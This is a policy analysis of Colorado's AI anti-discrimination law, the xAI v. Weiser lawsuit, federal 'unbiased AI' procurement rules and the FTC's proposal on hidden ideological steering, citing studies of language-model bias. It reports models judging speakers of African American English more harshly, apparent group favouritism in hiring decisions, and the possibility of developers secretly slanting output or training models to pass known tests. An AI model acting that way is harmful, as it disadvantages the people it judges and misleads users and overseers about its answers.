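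In the screening example, the model invites 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. If the employer has the vendor tune it until both rates reach 25%, some white applicants lose interviews so that the two groups' rates match. The department regards that as racial discrimination, whatever the employer's motives. The argument does not require a model to express anything, so it also covers software that produces only a score. It is therefore broader than xAI's speech claim and applies to every disparate-impact rule. The department's Office of Legal Counsel used much the same reasoning against the Title VII guidelines about six weeks later.

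The argument is weakest in what it infers from the word "inevitably". Some disparity will appear in almost any large set of results, but the act required reasonable care, not equal rates. An employer could also respond to a disparity without adjusting anything by race, for instance by dropping the penalty for career gaps. The department objects even to this if the aim is to change the racial balance, but on that view a better test becomes suspect if the employer adopted it for that reason.

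The claim that developers would adjust by race, and go too far, is an empirical one. xAI warns that they might "incidentally overcorrect". The most relevant evidence in its complaint is a study by Anthropic engineers, who found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people in some simulated decisions. xAI cites the study to show that companies already publish such tests, but it also shows that a model can err in that direction. It doesn't show what effect legal pressure would have, because Anthropic published it in December 2023, months before Colorado passed its law.

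The argument that Colorado authorised discrimination rests on the exemption. The department says the state forbade discrimination in general but excused discrimination that advances "diversity". Equal protection limits what a state can do, so the department has to treat the decision to excuse a private company as an act of the state. The exemption applied only to the 2024 act, so a company that used it to turn away white or male applicants could still have faced a claim under Title VII or Colorado's older civil rights law. "Authorised" therefore overstates what the state did, although the exemption still treated discrimination differently according to its purpose.

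### What happened in xAI v. Weiser

xAI, which HR Dive describes as a SpaceX subsidiary, sued on 9 April 2026 in the federal district court in Colorado. The defendant was Philip Weiser, the state's attorney general, who was responsible for enforcing the act but had called it "really problematic" the previous August. xAI also claimed that the act was too vague and that it regulated business outside Colorado, since it applied whenever a decision affected a Colorado resident, even one visiting a clinic in another state.

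The legislature was already under pressure to scale back the act. Governor Jared Polis had signed it "with reservations", partly because it regulated results regardless of intent. On 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, the governor's working group published a proposal to remove the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuit may still have hurried the repeal.

On 24 April the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. The Justice Department had never before intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios.

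All three parties then asked for a pause, pointing out that legislators might replace the act before it took effect, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. The order reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has three main parts:

- Weiser may not investigate or penalise violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
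- xAI must file that request, with an amended complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.
- All other deadlines are suspended until the court decides on the injunction.

The enforcement ban's wording is not limited to xAI. It also covers the replacement act Colorado passed in May, so the state may be unable to enforce the new duties for some time after they take effect on 1 January 2027.

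Colorado has been slow to finish its rules. The state Attorney General's Office filed a first draft on 11 August and issued a revised one on 6 October. When the public hearing was held on 26 October, final rules were not due until shortly before the new year, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). xAI's 28 days had therefore not begun. As of mid-November, the only docket activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October.

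No court has ruled on the merits of any claim in the case. Colorado has not filed an answer to the complaint, and Chung's order does not address who would win. Chung granted the pause because the parties agreed to it and it would spare them the cost of litigation.

### Which arguments reach beyond Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's new act omits the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exemption, so xAI would have to rewrite much of its complaint. Some of its arguments would apply to other rules, but others were about provisions that no longer exist.

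| Argument | Does it depend on the 2024 wording? | Factual premise that needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liability makes developers change their models | Partly. It needs a rule that makes the developer liable as well as the employer | Developers have no easier way to comply, such as separate instructions for hiring customers |
| The changed model expresses different views | No | Reducing bias in decisions also changes answers to political questions |
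| Models must produce false results | No, but a clear business-necessity defence weakens it | The original gap reflects real differences, and closing it makes the model less accurate |
| The state favours one viewpoint, or authorises discrimination | Yes. It needs the diversity exemption | Little, since the argument turns on the text |
| Disparate-impact liability compels discrimination | No. It would also apply to Title VII | Companies respond by adjusting results by race or sex, when they could drop unjustified requirements |

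xAI's complaint about the act's breadth also depends on the old wording. The 2024 act covered any AI-generated content that served as a basis for a consequential decision. xAI gave the example of a judge who has an AI system list applicants' names, law schools and grades in a spreadsheet before hiring a clerk. The new act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, so it would probably not cover the spreadsheet.

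xAI could still make a narrower version of its disclosure claim, because developers must still give their customers documentation (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). But the new act no longer requires developers to describe how they mitigate discrimination, so xAI would find it harder to argue that the documentation forces it to take a side in a political debate.

The liability argument still has some force for companies that sell models for hiring, but much less for those that sell only a general chatbot.

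## The case that the rules govern decisions and correct errors

Civil rights groups responded in July 2026, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed the policy statement that President Trump's December order called for. Under the proposal, an AI company that distorts its model's output for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving its customers. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models.

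On 31 July, the last day for comments, several groups asked the FTC to drop the proposal, partly because they doubted the agency's authority. They included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026); the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations; and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which works on behalf of people with low incomes. Between them, these groups and their allies argue that rejecting someone for a job or a loan is an act, that testing for bias makes models more accurate, that the laws mostly require testing and disclosure, and that people expect products to obey civil rights law anyway.

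### Turning someone down is an act

The ACLU agrees with xAI that building a model can involve protected editorial choices. It cites OpenAI's published guidelines for ChatGPT, which rule out erotica and gore and call for reliable sources on factual questions. But people also use models to direct vehicles, attack computer networks and decide who gets a job or a home. The ACLU counts these uses as conduct, and argues that a ban on discrimination, like a ban on outdoor fires, doesn't compel anyone to make a false statement.

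On this view, a landlord who turns away a tenant because of race breaks the same law whether the advice to do so came from a letting agent, a scoring program or a language model. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gives the example of a screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. The group calls it "bizarre" to suggest that a company deceives anyone by fixing such a system.

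This is the easiest case, because the applicants' records are alike and correcting the error hides nothing true about them. Critics of Colorado's act object mainly to liability for disparate impact, where the applicants' records may differ.

Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) make a similar distinction in *Comments of Free Press*, written on behalf of a media-policy group. They contrast the harms of refused benefits and imposed penalties with a government's complaint about the accuracy of ideological statements.

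### One model, many uses

The critics' best reply is that the developer only supplied a model that writes text, and any rejection came from a customer who acted on that text. According to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reads Colorado's act as requiring AI companies to avoid any output that might produce a disparate impact when a customer uses it in a foreseeable way. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, concludes that developers will inevitably restrict lawful speech, because people use AI tools in countless ways.

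A prompt that contains a résumé and asks for the candidate's main weaknesses might come from a recruiter, whose hiring decision could depend on the answer, or from the candidate, preparing for an interview. The developer often can't tell which. If the developer trains the model to play down career gaps because they count against women, the candidate loses a useful warning.

The ACLU argues that civil rights laws make companies consider fairness in their "non-editorial decisions" about building and using AI, but it doesn't explain how to recognise such a decision when one round of training affects both hiring scores and conversation.

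Some allies of this position make it harder to separate regulating decisions from regulating expression. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, also opposed the FTC's proposal. They argue that no neutral, unaltered model exists for a developer to return to, because post-training always involves choices about how a model should behave, and that these choices are protected expression. They made this argument against the FTC, but xAI starts from much the same premise. If every training choice is expression, a state that makes a developer retrain a model for fair hiring is also interfering with expression.

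To answer the critics, the civil rights groups would have to show that a developer can correct hiring decisions without changing the answers other users get, for example by correcting the scores after the model produces them. The critics would need a real case in which an anti-discrimination duty led a developer to change its general model, and the change made the model's lawful answers to other users vaguer or more slanted.

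The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law points out that the FTC cited no consumer whom a company had deceived by trying to comply with such a law. This is a fair criticism of the proposal, but it is weaker evidence that compliance would never lead to deception, because nobody has enforced Colorado's 2024 act, the only state AI law the FTC named.

### When unequal results come from errors

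NCLC argues that testing and removing bias makes AI systems "more accurate, not less". Developers can introduce discrimination by collecting data that leave some people out, labelling or weighting the data unfairly, choosing the wrong thing for the model to predict, or applying a pattern from one situation to another. The ACLU says communities of colour are overrepresented in criminal records, so models trained on those records are likely to be wrong about people.

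According to Jindia and colleagues, the research group AlgorithmWatch gave Google's image-labelling service a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer, and the service labelled it "gun". It labelled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". When the researchers laid a salmon-coloured patch over the dark-skinned person's hand, the label changed from "gun" to "monocular". That label was also wrong, but the test suggests that skin colour helped to produce the more dangerous mistake. A developer who removed that influence would be correcting a factual error.

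Jindia and colleagues cite a subtler example from health care. An algorithm for distributing medical funding used patients' past spending to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients spent less in the early stages of an illness, so the algorithm produced lower estimates of their need. Yet people may spend less because they have less money. Even if the spending figures were accurate, the estimates of need could be wrong because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to measure.

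Using spending to measure illness is a mistake that a matched-pair test could miss, but a gap in funding between equally sick Black and white patients would reveal it. This is a strong argument for examining results by group. Replacing spending with a better measure of illness would make the allocation both more accurate and more equal.

### What LinkedIn's matching system shows

The ACLU's main example of inaccuracy is a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, whatever their qualifications. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), the original account, reports that the system ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a position or answer a recruiter. LinkedIn had excluded name, age, gender and race from the data, but the system still picked up differences in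 how men and women behaved. Men more often applied for jobs above their level of experience, while women tended to apply only when they met the requirements. John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president, said the system might therefore recommend more senior jobs to one group than to an equally qualified one.

Whether this was an error depends on what the ranking was for. It may have accurately predicted who would apply, but it was a misleading guide to who could do the job, because eagerness to apply is not the same as ability. A recruiter has some reason to care about both. The ACLU's description fits a ranking of ability, but the system had been built partly to predict who would apply.

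In 2018, LinkedIn deployed a second algorithm that adjusted the recommendations to include a representative distribution of men and women, rather than simply removing eagerness from the ranking. This comes close to the balancing by sex that the Justice Department objects to. The example shows that leaving out gender does not prevent unequal results, but MIT Technology Review gives no figures on whether the new recommendations matched people to jobs more accurately.

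No rule like Colorado's forced the change. LinkedIn had also begun researching fairness in 2017 and later built a toolkit to find bias in its own data and algorithms, according to Tech Brew's *LinkedIn open sources algorithmic auditing toolkit* (2020). A company may have commercial reasons to run such tests, because recruiters get a worse service if they never see qualified women.

LinkedIn's system was a recommender, not a language model, and it gave no political answers that a fix could distort. The fix is still relevant to the dispute over general-purpose models because LinkedIn kept the original ranking engine and corrected its results afterwards. A company that uses a language model to score applicants could do something similar without retraining the model. This would be harder if the model wrote a paragraph about each candidate, because there would be no single number to adjust.

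Most of the other examples also concern technology other than language models. NCLC cites the property company Redfin, which was challenged for offering no marketing service for houses below a minimum price, allegedly to the disadvantage of communities of colour. That business policy could produce unequal results without a trained model. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law does cite research that found linguistic bias in ChatGPT, but to support its claim that ChatGPT amplified gender stereotypes, it cites a study of image generators.

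The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues would support these groups' case better than the evidence they rely on, because it tested language models and changed only the candidate's name.

### Unequal results that are not errors

The critics can accept all these corrections and still object that accurate information sometimes produces unequal results, as with the programming language that fewer women than men knew. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC is concerned about companies that steer their models away from correct answers without telling users. NCLC's claim is therefore too broad as it stands. When testing reveals a gap, someone still has to find out whether an error caused it.

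The meaning of "accuracy" is also a problem for both sides. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the term is clear in medical diagnosis, where one can check the answer, and less clear in judging job applications. They argue that it makes no sense for a language model's behaviour as a whole, because many prompts have no single correct response. If so, the FTC cannot assume that mitigation makes a chatbot less accurate, and NCLC cannot assume the opposite.

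Both claims are easier to test on a narrow task such as lending. Researchers could compare a lending model's predictions before and after mitigation with which borrowers repaid. NCLC's claim would require the corrected model to predict repayment better, while the FTC's would require evidence that a model became worse because its developer was trying to avoid liability. The comparison would still be incomplete because nobody knows whether the people the lender rejected would have repaid.

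### Duties to test, document and explain

The groups also argue that the laws don't require a model to express any particular opinion. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) lists Utah, New York, Washington, Colorado and California as states whose AI laws require disclosures, either about how companies use AI in decisions or about AI-generated content. It adds that most state AI bills deal with narrow subjects, such as deepfakes or the risks chatbots pose to children.

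NCLC argues that checking an AI system for discrimination continues what banks already do with older models. It notes that federal rules encourage creditors to test their own systems for compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that bank regulators issued guidance on validating models in 2011. The banks' experience suggests the burden may be manageable, but it is little evidence of whether the same duties would alter a chatbot's answers, because a credit score contains no political statements.

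The argument fits some laws better than others. An employer can publish the selection rates that New York City's audit law requires without taking a view on why they differ. Colorado's 2024 act went further. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, observes that the act did not expressly require ideological bias but did require measures against algorithmic discrimination. EPIC classifies the act as a disclosure law, a description that omits the duty xAI most objected to.

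Critics base their reply on that duty. A law can influence an opinion without naming it, since liability for unequal results gives a developer a reason to avoid some answers on disputed subjects such as crime or differences between the sexes. That reason is weak if the law requires developers to publish numbers, and stronger if it requires them to prevent foreseeable harm.

The ACLU also warns the FTC that courts have repeatedly rejected laws that compel companies to state their policy views on politically charged topics. xAI makes much the same argument against Colorado's requirement that it describe how it mitigates discrimination. The civil rights groups would have to show that companies can meet such a requirement with facts about tests and results, and the critics would have to identify a disclosure that nobody could write without taking a political side.

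### What people expect

The last argument rebuts the FTC's charge of deception. EPIC reasons that someone who applies for a flat or a loan assumes that the company obeys the law, including laws against discrimination, so compliance cannot mislead them. The ACLU adds that consumers include the people an AI system judges, not only those who operate it. A rejected applicant's expectations therefore matter as much as the landlord's.

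The polls support this less directly than the groups suggest. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, found that 75% of people want companies that use AI for decisions about housing, loans and jobs to prove that their systems do not discriminate, as both EPIC and NCLC report. Two thirds support testing for racial and gender bias before AI is used this way. The ACLU cites a British survey in which 91% of adults said developers and users of AI should treat people fairly. The polls measure what people want, which may differ from what they expect. People who disagree about whether fairness means equal treatment or equal results can also give the same answer to the British question.

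The FTC instead assumes that people who ask an AI system a question expect an accurate answer unless the company clearly tells them otherwise, according to Steptoe. As evidence that people trust AI, the FTC cited a report that 91% of users of one company's AI did not check its output. NCLC objects that the study tracked only 11 of 24 recommended behaviours and could not detect checks that people made elsewhere. NCLC also cites a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. But low trust is a difficult argument for the groups to use, because people who distrust AI may also expect it to discriminate.

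The two expectations are usually compatible. A landlord can want a correct report of a tenant's payment history while the tenant expects race to play no part in the decision. The expectations conflict only if avoiding unlawful discrimination requires the company to withhold or change correct information. A more useful survey would describe such a case and ask people what they would expect the system to do. The FTC would need most respondents to expect the unaltered answer, while the civil rights groups would need most to expect the company to change it to comply with the law.

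## Federal neutrality rules and the case against any official test of viewpoint

The Trump administration accused Colorado of forcing ideology into AI models while setting its own requirements for what models may express. Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to demand truthfulness and political neutrality from the language models they buy. The FTC's proposed policy statement would go further and treat hidden ideological steering as deceiving consumers. Several free-expression groups oppose that plan because they think no government should judge a model's viewpoint, whether it leans left or right.

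### What Executive Order 14319 requires

The purchasing rules began with Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
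- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order defines DEI broadly to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. The definition also covers "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

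Some items on this list are much easier to test than others. A matched-pair test can show whether a model discriminates by race, and anyone can check a factual claim against the record. But people disagree about how much systemic racism or unconscious bias explains, and an order that treats these ideas as dogma takes a side. The order's examples are also mixed. Besides Google's image generator, it cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races, which is a difference in treatment, and a model that told users not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is an opinion about ethics.

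The order's remedies are milder than its language. It applies only to federal purchases and advises the government to be "hesitant" about regulating how privately sold models work. A vendor can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. Read literally, this might let a vendor sell a model with a political lean as long as users can see the instructions behind it, though the ban on manipulating answers to favor a dogma could still rule it out. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

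### Memo M-26-04 and what vendors disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the order into purchasing instructions on 11 December 2025. Its director's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". The memo covers any language model that an executive agency buys, whatever the intended use. It exempts national security systems and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. Agencies need not apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should still check those models.

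For every purchase, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

1. An acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model.
2. A model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks, mitigations and test scores.
3. Tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users.
4. A way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

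An agency can ask for more if the planned use requires it, such as when the public will use the model. The vendor might then have to explain which training steps affect factual accuracy, what instructions its system prompts contain for handling contradictory information, and which outputs its filters block. The agency can also request the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. A reseller may have to list its own changes to the developer's model. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

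An agency may, but need not, ask a vendor about any changes it made to comply with regulation from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". That wording covers American states as well as foreign countries, so a vendor that had retrained its model because of Colorado's law would have to tell an agency that asked.

The memo's timetable has four parts:

| When | What agencies must do |
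|---|---|
| From 11 December 2025 | Put the two principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model |
| By 11 March 2026 | Update purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations |
| Before extending an existing contract | Add the same terms where practicable |
| 11 December 2027 | Nothing further, because the memo lapses unless OMB extends it |

Agencies should also describe the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. However, Vought did not define "ideological", choose a benchmark or set a passing score, so two agencies could test the same model and disagree about whether it is neutral.

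### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, applies the memo to the department's contracts. Officers must insert an "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" clause into contracts that involve language models, and contractors must pass it down to every subcontractor. Vendors must support independent testing, including prompt pairs and checks on whether the model's answers drift over time. The letter exempts management and operating contracts, which the department uses to run its laboratories, because the rules are hard to apply to research.

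The same letter requires vendors to submit a plan for testing and mitigating bias, which it defines as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes". The department must also assess a system's civil rights implications before buying it. These duties resemble those in Colorado's 2024 act. At least one federal department therefore expects vendors both to reduce unfair outcomes and to keep their models ideologically neutral. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a duty to mitigate bias puts ideology into models.

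The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has proposed a stricter clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), appeared on 6 March and drew heavy criticism from industry, and a revised version followed on 17 June. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the agency softened most of the terms but tightened the one on neutrality. Contractors would have to "ensure" that a model complies, rather than make "commercial efforts to ensure" it, as the March draft required. GSA also removed DEI as its example of a dogma and listed ways a developer might introduce one, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

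Under the June draft, GSA could run automated tests on a model at any time and would have to reveal the questions only when it used the results against the contractor. GSA could argue that vendors might train a model to pass a test they had seen. But secrecy also keeps contractors from knowing in advance which answer to a disputed question the agency considers neutral. The contractor would at least receive written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and GSA would cap the removal costs. The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August.

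Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the 2025 order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally decide what speech it adopts. But purchasing rules can also affect people outside government. If xAI is right that Colorado's law would have changed Grok for everyone, a developer that wants federal contracts has a similar reason to change its general model. The developer might avoid this by giving agencies their own system prompt, since the memo mentions customisable instructions as a feature vendors can offer. A company that sells hiring tools in Colorado could do the same for its customers there.

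### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's proposal covers the private market, which the 2025 order expressed hesitation about regulating. The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments, released the text on 1 July 2026 and published it on 7 July as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), at 91 Fed. Reg. 41638. On 22 June, Jung (2026) noted that the statement was already more than two months overdue under the December 2025 executive order that called for it.

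The statement does not appear to be final. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal on 31 August, a month after comments closed, and no final version has been found.

The legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company's claim, omission or conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out how the FTC would apply this test to AI. The FTC assumes that AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give users the best output that technology and resources allow. It concludes that users reasonably expect truthful answers, and that a company misleads them if it secretly steers its model toward some other goal.

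The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to "correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". The developer's motive would not matter, even if it wanted to comply with state law.

A model that hallucinates, or makes something up, because of technical limits would not violate section 5, though a company that misled people about how often this happens might. The FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, a limit that even Sayyed (2026), who criticises most of the proposal, calls sensible. The FTC would therefore need evidence of what the developer was trying to do, because a wrong answer alone could not prove its case.

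A company could avoid liability by telling users what its model prioritises. A line in the terms of service might not be enough, and the further the model departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Arnold & Porter point out that the FTC has not made clear whether it would be enough for a company to state that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. This may be the most important gap in the proposal for a company that sells a hiring tool.

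### Whether it could override state law

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law in three main ways. Congress can say so in a statute, it can take over a whole field such as nuclear safety, or the two laws can conflict. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains that only conflict is available as a basis here, because section 5 contains no preemption clause and every state has its own consumer protection law. The FTC therefore argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers conflicts with section 5.

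Few people would dispute this in principle, but the FTC has to find such a law. It chose Colorado's, and it objects to both the original act and its replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC reasons that a company that could be liable for its customers' discriminatory decisions might alter its model's output without telling anyone.

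Sayyed observes that the FTC's own treatment of disclosure weakens this argument. A vendor that adjusts a résumé ranker to comply with Colorado law, and tells employers it has done so, has obeyed the state and deceived nobody. The laws would directly conflict only if the state forbade that disclosure, but Colorado's 2024 act required developers to describe their mitigation measures to customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, likewise concludes that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

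As a fallback, the FTC could argue that a state law is an obstacle to the purpose of a federal one. Courts sometimes find a conflict on this ground even if a company could obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely because they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. This is a better argument than impossibility, but it depends on the same unproven claim as xAI's lawsuit, that liability for decisions changes what a model tells its users.

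Another weakness is that the document is a policy statement, which explains how an agency reads the law but binds neither companies nor courts. IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* contrasts it with the Credit Practices Rule of the 1980s, in which the FTC banned certain debt collection tactics that some states allowed. A federal appeals court upheld that rule because the FTC had written it to displace state law only where the two directly conflicted. To displace state AI laws in the same way, the FTC would probably need a formal rule that specified the forbidden practices.

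The statement could still influence companies without preempting anything. Steptoe advises AI companies to consider whether their public claims about accuracy match what they train their models to do. A cautious developer might also drop a bias mitigation measure to avoid an investigation. That pressure would be the opposite of the pressure xAI attributes to Colorado.

### Why some groups reject any official test

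TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that the FTC cannot judge a company's promise of accuracy without judging the content of its speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cite a 2004 petition that asked the commission to investigate Fox News for its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chair at the time, refused because there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". The *Encyclopedia Americana* made an even bolder promise in 1922, when it advertised itself as free of political and religious bias "of any kind", but the FTC pursued encyclopaedia publishers over their sales methods, not the balance of their articles.

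The commission has sometimes challenged advertisements for publications. In 1967 it ruled against Rodale Press, whose advertisements promised that readers of a health book could prevent most diseases. But Szóka and colleagues say such cases involved health claims that were easy to disprove. An AI company's statement that it aims to be reliable is vaguer, and the law usually treats a seller's vague praise of its own product as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes literally.

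Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. A federal agency would decide that papers had promised to report the truth, then order any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. The groups see no relevant difference when the product is a chatbot. They also argue that the FTC has already shown which opinions it would target, because its examples of distortion are "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". A later commission could use the same power against models whose answers on vaccines, climate science or American history it disliked.

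This is the most persuasive objection because it doesn't depend on one's view of DEI. Even a supporter of the current policy has to consider whether the next administration should have the same power.

The groups also dispute the FTC's account of what people expect. The commission cites no surveys or complaints, and the advertising it quotes differs by company. xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Someone who chooses between them on that basis already knows that developers have different aims. Earlier FTC cases about AI concerned narrower claims, such as that a chatbot could replace a lawyer.

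According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not editorial judgment. It could add that companies remain free to build a slanted model if they admit the slant. The comparison with Fox News is also weak in one respect, because viewers can watch the channel and judge its politics for themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question about wages may have no way to notice that the developer has slanted the answer.

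That reply works for specific promises. If a company advertised that it gave its model no instructions on political topics, but its system prompt contained some, the FTC could prove the claim false by reading the prompt, without deciding whether the instructions were good. The reply is much weaker for the general promise of the "best output possible", because the FTC would first have to decide what the best answer was.

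The disclosure option raises a free speech problem of its own. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the notice would make a company declare that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which many developers would consider false. They would accept a duty to publish facts, such as sources of training data or an existing system prompt. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. Executive Order 14319 lets vendors comply by making similar disclosures, so the administration's purchasing policy is closer to its critics' position on disclosure than the FTC's proposal is.

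Opponents of the FTC's plan disagree about state AI laws. The Cato Institute agrees with the commission that these laws threaten free speech, but urges the commission to restrain itself for the same reason. The ACLU opposes the FTC's statement and defends civil rights laws, because it considers a hiring decision to be conduct rather than speech. Both positions are consistent. Someone can oppose any official judgment of a model's opinions and still support a ban on rejecting applicants because of their race, as long as enforcing the ban doesn't require the government to review those opinions.

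### One question about pay

Suppose a user asks a model, "Why do women earn less than men?" in an imaginary country where women who work full time earn $80 for every $100 that men earn. Among people with the same occupation, hours and experience, women earn $94 for every $100. The model can report, without taking sides, that $14 of the $20 gap is associated with differences in occupation, hours and experience, and that $6 remains.

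One model's answer is that men and women mostly do different jobs and work different hours, while another's is that employers and society undervalue women. Both answers can quote the figures correctly, but the figures don't show why women are in lower-paid occupations. If employers keep women out of the better jobs, comparing people within the same occupation hides that discrimination, but if women prefer the other jobs, the $80 figure makes discrimination look larger than it is. The last $6 might come from unequal treatment or from some difference the statistics missed.

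A third model gives both figures and lists possible explanations. This seems fairer, but its developer still had to decide which explanations to include. Executive Order 14319 classes one possible explanation, unconscious bias, as DEI, but omitting it would leave out a hypothesis that readers might want to weigh, which fits poorly with the order's requirement for scientific inquiry. M-26-04 doesn't name the concept, so an agency that follows the memo's wording could accept an answer with or without it.

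Prompt pairs avoid part of this problem. A tester could ask the model for the best case that discrimination causes most of the wage gap, then for the best case that personal choices do. The tester would then check whether the model agreed to both requests, argued both with similar care, and added warnings to only one. This measures even-handedness without deciding the true cause. But someone still has to decide which questions deserve equal treatment. A model should not give two equally confident answers about whether the gap exists, because that is clear from the wage figures.

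An agency could therefore write fairly neutral requirements into a contract. The model would have to report the figures correctly, state which groups they compare and what they leave open, and treat opposing requests alike. None of these requirements depends on an official theory of why women earn less. The FTC could also act without such a theory if a developer promised complete figures and secretly trained its model to hide either the $80 or the $94. But if the model gave both figures and spent three paragraphs on discrimination and one on occupational choice, the FTC would have to decide how much space each explanation deserved before it could call the answer distorted.

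## Which groups language models favour and disfavour

Several language models are more likely to select a woman for a job than a man with the same résumé, but suggest a lower salary for her. Others produce positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt mentions race, but harsh judgments of people who write in African American English. No group does best in every test. Results can differ depending on whether researchers study the associations and descriptions in a model's text or its decisions about people.

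### Dialect and stereotyped associations

African American English has its own grammar, in which "He be working late" means that he usually works late. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in this dialect and in Standard American English, without mentioning race, and compared what the models predicted about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they also chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statements were in African American English.

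When a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the same models produced comparatively positive stereotypes. This contrast was especially strong in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Both models are now old, and OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5.

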